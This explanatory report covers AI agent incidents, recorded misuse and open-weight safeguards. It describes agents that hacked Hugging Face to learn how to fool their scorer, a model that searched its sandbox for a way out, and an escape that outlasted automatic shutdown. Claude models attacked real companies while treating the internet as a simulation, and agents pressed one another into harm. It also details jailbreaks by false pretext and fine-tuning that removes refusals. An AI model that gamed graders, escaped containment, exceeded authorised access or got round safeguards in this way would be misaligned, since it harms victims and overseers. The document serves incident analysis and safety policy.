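### Why the agents attacked

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) first said that they had broken in to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag, but they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

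Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training on such tasks rewards cheating unless the grader catches every cheat.

OpenAI found that its training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a high score. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer system became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

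The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO". This fits Vaid's finding that agents cheat far more often after seeing a teammate get away with it. Other agents in the incident called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

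Persistence made matters worse, since agents that worked longer on a task were more likely to join the message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* describes a separate case, in which an internal model built to work alone for hours or days spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post its results publicly. Earlier models had given up. Customers want agents that don't give up easily, so competition gives developers a reason to train models to be persistent.

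### A misuse test that removed protections against accidents

To find out how much a model could help a criminal, testers have to turn off its refusals and filters. Otherwise they can't see what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards. But the safeguards also help keep an agent from attacking someone by accident, so the hacking test, which was meant to help prevent misuse, made an accident more likely. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and tools it uses in its products, the tendency to break into surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold.

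This conflict explains why the filters were off, but not why monitoring was missing, since monitoring a model doesn't make it worse at hacking. OpenAI already used programs to check agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many training runs, but it didn't use them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident. Even so, the company could have run the same test with closer monitoring and stronger isolation, though this would have taken some extra money and time.

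Other tests inside AI companies may have the same weakness. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards often aren't in place. Chan called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that they ran hacking tests without the safeguards their customers get. Those tests don't show how the companies run models in everyday internal work, and OpenAI says it was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents.

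Chan's point limits what published safety tests can show, because a jailbreak test or a cheating rate usually describes a product, while some of the most capable models are still inside the company with different instructions and fewer filters. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover one such model, the research model that carried out most of the breach.

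### Whether competition was to blame

OpenAI's reports, Forlini's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) do not attribute the missed warnings to competitive pressure. Reporting on the Uber crash, however, linked the switched-off brake to worries about rivals.

Some details of the OpenAI incident are consistent with haste. The company resumed hacking tests the day after rebuilding a server that its agents had taken over. When it later tightened its controls, it said it was doing so "at the cost of research velocity", which implies the looser controls had saved time. But staff at a company with no rivals could also misjudge an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models, has reported an incident in its own testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

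Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Emails from late June could show investigators why staff let the test run, which a technical report written afterwards does not explain.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, and three researchers spent six days at its offices. They studied the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. The inquiry's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own network. The researchers therefore had no mandate to explain why OpenAI had missed the warnings.

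The researchers received about 1,300 extremely long agent transcripts. To read them all on site, each researcher would have had to finish about 72 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to Gioino, Chan called such tools "super, super unreliable".

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

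Wijk and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after an accident. The investigators acknowledge that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by its conclusions. They still published an account of the agents' motives that differed from the one OpenAI had first given, and OpenAI twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. Their findings about what the agents did are fairly trustworthy, but the report is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's management, which they didn't investigate.

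Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August. Forlini points out that the report still omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Security specialists said the report also left open what standards and controls the industry should adopt, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

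### What changed, and a second escape

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would by default pause a test after a serious alert like the one in June. The company also tightened isolation and began training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

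These changes slowed OpenAI's training. The company paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that research chief Mark Chen said the company had moved 5 to 10% of its computing resources away from training. A responsible developer accepts sacrifices like these, but OpenAI accepted them only after an accident that prompted official investigations and wider calls to slow AI development.

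Another research model escaped on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This time monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again. Chen said that the earlier escapes all came from a few models and flawed test procedures that the company had since dropped, but the September escape shows that dropping those procedures wasn't enough.

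More harm from the earlier incidents became public. The Australian government said that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had said in August that the Hugging Face incident didn't affect customer data. That statement is hard to reconcile with the leak unless it was a separate incident.

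### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Claude was told during the tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out.

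In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

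These incidents were milder than OpenAI's in some ways. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempts to coordinate or hide evidence. But the incidents were harder to notice. The two victims that Anthropic reached first hadn't detected the intrusions, and Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude's written reasoning treated the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation two months later, after its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous, and the researchers concluded that it had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model's decision to stop was also partly luck, since it kept attacking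 in most replays.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour. A separate monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's reliance on similar monitoring. In simulated versions of the incident, newer Claude models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, which is still high but lower than the 80% for Mythos 5.

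Axios notes that Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing. Other companies' silence is weak evidence that they have had no accidents, because Anthropic found its own only by looking for them. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR that is broader than the one at OpenAI. It will last at least eight weeks, and METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

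### What driverless cars can measure

Driverless cars also cause accidents, but their accident rate can be measured. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but American regulators require driverless car companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of it.

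A good average safety record can hide a particular weakness. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

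Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors and a former rival of Waymo, never recovered from its worst accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise halted its service, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that people inside Cruise blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety in its rivalry with Waymo.

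Cruise's collapse suggests that a company can lose by cutting corners when its accidents are public and a regulator can stop it. Cruise needed a state permit to keep operating, whereas OpenAI decided for itself to resume its hacking tests on 7 July.

Waymo's safety can be measured because its cars do one job and every mile is a comparable chance to crash. Injuries are usually obvious, and Waymo's record can be compared with that of human drivers on similar roads. But this method works only for fairly common accidents. American traffic kills roughly one person per 80 million miles, so ordinary drivers would have had only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few for a precise comparison.

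General-purpose agents have no standard unit of use for measuring accident rates, as cars have miles. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. Its wider search covered 481 million transcripts and confirmed seven, or one in about 69 million. The first rate is almost 3,000 times the second, though both describe nearly the same incidents. Neither rate measures the risk that a customer's agent will cause harm, because the first search covered only hacking tests and the second included millions of transcripts with no sign of internet access.

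The risks also vary widely by task, since an agent may edit a spreadsheet one day and manage a company's servers the next. Its victims may never find out what it did. Developers replace their models every few months, so a good record may belong to a model that customers no longer use. Agents can also fail together. The message board shows that the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack didn't make their decisions independently, so the attack counts as one accident.

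## Recorded misuse and what developers caught

Misuse is even harder to count than accidents, because the people responsible try to hide it. Much of what the public knows about it comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe people they caught using their models to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), one of the most detailed, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

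### How developers find misuse

Anthropic discovers some misuse by investigating blocked requests. In May 2026 one of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about a virus, and staff then found a platform that supplied Claude to dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In another case, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, led Anthropic to someone using Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Staff also look for signs that one operator controls many accounts. Once they understand an operation, they ban its accounts and often warn the authorities or other companies.

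All these methods miss some misuse. A buyer for Russian defence customers sent Claude price enquiries and tender documents that each looked ordinary on their own. A team in Yemen that was building guided rockets split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. The biologists' platform sent its requests through a service that kept no record of their content.

Threat reports cover only the misuse that a developer noticed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's data would then understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it describes the September ones as its most notable and novel rather than typical.

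Counts of banned accounts are less selective but harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Misuse may not have risen eightfold, because the totals include every kind of rule-breaking, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and they also rise when detection improves or when banned users open new accounts. One account also doesn't always represent one person. Two Chinese AI developers, Alibaba and Moonshot, each used thousands of fake accounts, while a single reseller's account served more than a dozen customers.

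A smaller study gives a better idea of what attackers want. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) describes accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% had used it to spread between machines in a network they had already broken into, which happens much later in an attack.

### How far the misuse had gone

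In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude in a spying campaign. They got past Claude's refusals by telling it that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work without human help. The campaign had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the hackers had got into a small number of them. Its monitoring caught the hackers only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

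By September 2026, Anthropic was finding criminals and lone activists who worked in much the same way. The table gives some of its cases.

| Who used Claude | Purpose | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | Stealing secrets from governments and drone makers, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | More than 20 organisations targeted, email stolen from at least eight |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stealing data for ransom | Over a terabyte taken from one company, and the data of about 200 client organisations taken from another |
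| One French-speaking activist | Exposing people linked to a political movement | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and a searchable site of personal data on the dark web |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them students | Spying and finding unknown software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted, at least three breached |
| An app studio in China | Running dating apps on which AI posed as real people | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
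| A French advertising agency | Publishing slanted stories on about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, most with little sign of real readers |
| A weapons team in Yemen | Writing guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test firing, which apparently failed |

In the hacking cases, many victims had already lost their data when Anthropic acted, so a ban could only prevent further thefts. Investigators also had little time, since one attacker went from a single stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic did better against propaganda because it often sees influence operations while their organisers are still writing the fake articles they plan to spread.

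Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards, which Anthropic says greatly reduce what the models can do for hackers, may be part of the reason. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine months in question, and the older models were evidently good enough for most of these attackers.

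OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI reported stopping more than 40 networks since February 2024 and concluded that attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a hacker who asked Gemini for help attacking a system. Gemini refused, but it helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The report also describes malware that Russian military hackers had already used against Ukraine. The malware got its instructions from Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so monitoring Gemini could not have caught it.

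### Scientists and dangerous biology

Anthropic's September report includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could also help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic believes no other company has published evidence of this kind.

Anthropic's filters limited the help in two of the cases. They blocked the grant application, which proposed work at a military institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In the other, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the research was still at a very early stage.

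The filters let most of the work through in the other three cases. One reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and one asked Claude to describe certain proteins vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic designed these filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so they don't stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries.

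In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official in charge of biological defence, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking AI's help to build harmful pathogens. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) wrote that she was "very, very worried" and noted that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place.

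Anthropic itself draws a milder conclusion. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm and doesn't consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published before these cases, found no strong evidence in companies' tests that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, partly because the tests arguably miss important physical obstacles. But the scientists in these cases weren't amateurs. The smallpox-family application described access to high-containment laboratories, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. For people like them, the question is how much a model speeds up their work, which nobody has measured.

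Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. The scientists did disguise their identities, but anyone in an unsupported country has to do that to use Claude, even for harmless research. Outsiders can't investigate further because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

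WDBO, an American broadcaster, notes that the report came out while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced their resignation over safety. Anthropic therefore had an interest in looking vigilant, but it included some embarrassing details. After the ban in May, for example, the biologists' platform began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude had written much of the code for this.

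### The attacks of autumn 2026

Governments and victims can also report attacks that no AI developer noticed. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers used software that lets AI agents run hacking tools by themselves. Its makers had intended it for authorised security tests, but the attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for later.

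According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026).

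Nobody can tell from these reports how much of the rise AI caused. Many people suspect that AI played a part in the Japanese breaches, but a company that has lost data may never learn what software the thief used. Reports can also increase faster than attacks. When ShinyHunters affiliates took 200 organisations' data from one software company, that single break-in could have led to 200 reports.

AI can even lead to more attacks by people who don't use it. Software makers now use AI to find flaws and sometimes fix hundreds in one update. Each fix can reveal a flaw that attackers can exploit on machines that haven't been updated. However, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. If AI-assisted attacks rose while total attacks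 did not, some attackers may only have switched from older tools to AI.

The effect of one developer's safeguards is even harder to see in such figures. The same hacking software can run on Claude, a rival's model or an open one, and victims may not know which was used. Anthropic's safeguards could have prevented many attacks even if the total rose because of other companies' models.

The NCSC's main message was that ordinary security still works. It found that attackers were using common tools to exploit old weaknesses, and that best practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. Most of the techniques in Anthropic's cases, such as phishing and the use of stolen passwords, were familiar too.

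Some of those cases are less reassuring. The French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The Chinese-speaking hackers found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month, and updates can't protect against a flaw that nobody has fixed. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer did.

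Good security also protects only the organisations that practise it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames the danger on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long. But unlike banning users, fixing a flaw protects an organisation whichever model an attacker uses.

### Where banned users go

When a developer bans a user, the harm may stop, shrink or move to another model. The evidence so far consists of individual cases, and in several of them the user soon got around the ban.

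Some banned users returned to the same developer. The operator of the biologists' platform regained access to Claude within days and was using new identities within weeks. Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models (a practice called distillation), quickly shifted to a second group of fake accounts after Anthropic banned the first group of nearly 5,000.

Other users relied on stolen API keys, the codes that let a paying customer's software use Claude, instead of their own accounts. The French-speaking activist did this for a month, blending in with the customers' traffic. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks. The NCSC's mention of illegal resellers suggests that such access is now easy to buy.

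The clearest evidence that users move between companies comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. It tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The biologists' platform switched models automatically, and its developer wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Both cases fit FAR.AI's finding that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others.

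A few users had prepared to work without AI companies. The Yemeni team had built an offline simulation toolkit that didn't rely on Claude. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences had also connected that software to a model on a private network.

Safeguards did make some users accept less than they wanted. The bird flu researcher worked with weak models for weeks, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model, but every route to it failed.

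How much a banned user loses depends on the next-best model available. According to an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, open models have become extremely useful for organising various kinds of cyberattack. The article cites an evaluation in which the Chinese open model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured hacking tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. The autumn attacks that the NCSC described relied on old weaknesses, so a hacker banned from Claude could probably have carried out many of them with an open model. A ban should achieve more against tasks that need a leading model's full ability, such as finding unknown flaws or planning advanced biological research.

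Developers' records of misuse are lopsided because a developer may recognise a banned user who returns but usually loses sight of one who leaves. Suppose a developer bans 100 equally active attackers, and 40 return and carry on as before. If the other 60 give up, the ban reduces the harm by 60%. If they move to a model that is half as useful to them, the reduction is 30%, and if the new model is equally useful, there is no reduction. The developer's records would look the same in all three cases.

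AI companies could learn more by comparing records. Anthropic already shares some findings with competitors, including the companies whose models the dating-app studio used alongside Claude. If companies matched the payment details and internet addresses of banned users, they could measure how many reappear at a rival. They couldn't track anyone who runs an open model on a private computer, so breach investigators would also need to record, where possible, which model an attacker used and how they got access to it.

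With such records, researchers could study what happens after one developer tightens its safeguards against a particular kind of attack. If those attacks then fell relative to other kinds, the safeguards probably prevented some harm. If their number stayed the same but more of them used rival or open models, the safeguards probably shifted the harm to those models without reducing it.

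## Models released with open weights

A hacker banned by Anthropic can download an open-weight model and run it on rented servers, where the model's developer can't monitor how it is used. The developer makes its most important safety decision only once, when it publishes the weights.

### What a developer gives up

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer control who has access to it, or filter and monitor its use. As the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they also can't improve the safeguards on copies that people already have.

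Being unable to withdraw a model matters for accidents as well as misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. It could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

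Researchers know of thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Only protections built into the weights are certain to survive a model's release. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or it can try to keep the model from learning dangerous things.

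### Why refusals don't last

Several research groups found in 2023 that a little further training could stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Sometimes a few harmful examples were enough, and even fine-tuning on harmless material could weaken the safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities a model already has. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold answers but leaves the knowledge in its weights, so more training can make the model give those answers again.

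Researchers have since designed models to resist such tampering. They often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack these defences, even the best fail within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, searching for the most damaging settings of each. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Tampering pushed every model above 0.74, including five that researchers had specially hardened. A convincing answer may still be wrong, so these scores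 measure the loss of refusals better than they measure danger.

Some leading open models have such weak safeguards that misusing them hardly requires tampering. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered misuse when it tested recent open models.

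### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Users can't extract information from a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without biology documents that could help with weapons. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

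The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. On questions about the removed subject, they did no better than chance in the harder of two question formats. When the researchers then tried to teach them the subject, the models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood.

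But a filtered model still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence worked when fine-tuning was combined with supplying such passages. The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000, although it covered only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge.

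Those models were far smaller than frontier models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model was about as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was only about one 30th. This trend is encouraging, but assuming it holds for frontier models would be a large extrapolation.

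Filtering works for specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents, but much less well for general tendencies such as being abusive. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and defending it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker with expert staff, OpenAI's best training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They cut the model's refusals almost to zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

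OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average in biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. It scored below o3 in hacking, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level, which in biology means the ability to meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below that level. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

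The results were less encouraging for filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' result, because a model trained on half of the material on a subject can still learn most of it.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models and found that it added little. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the last, none looks like a large step, but the tenth is 63% more capable than the model before the first. They say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk, and they expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues.

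Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. A responsible developer could publish weights after a test like OpenAI's, but few developers seem to run one, and a more capable model would be less likely to pass.

### How far behind open models are

Closed developers' safeguards matter most for abilities that no open model has yet. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long open models take to catch up by finding, for each leading open model, the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general index of ability. AISI has estimated the lag for hacking, as has *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), published by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier figure for general ability.

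| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

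The lag shrinks when a new open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November.

In hacking, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Barry's slightly longer figure doesn't prove that the gap widened again, because the tests were different. Barry also made the estimate nearly three weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so it can't reflect that model.

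These figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the companies let defenders use those models before release, the defenders' head start could be longer than the table shows.

### What a delay is worth

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting Anthropic's best hacking model matters little when open models are so close behind. That would be right if safeguards had to keep an ability from attackers forever, but AISI gives them the more modest purpose of giving defenders time to prepare.

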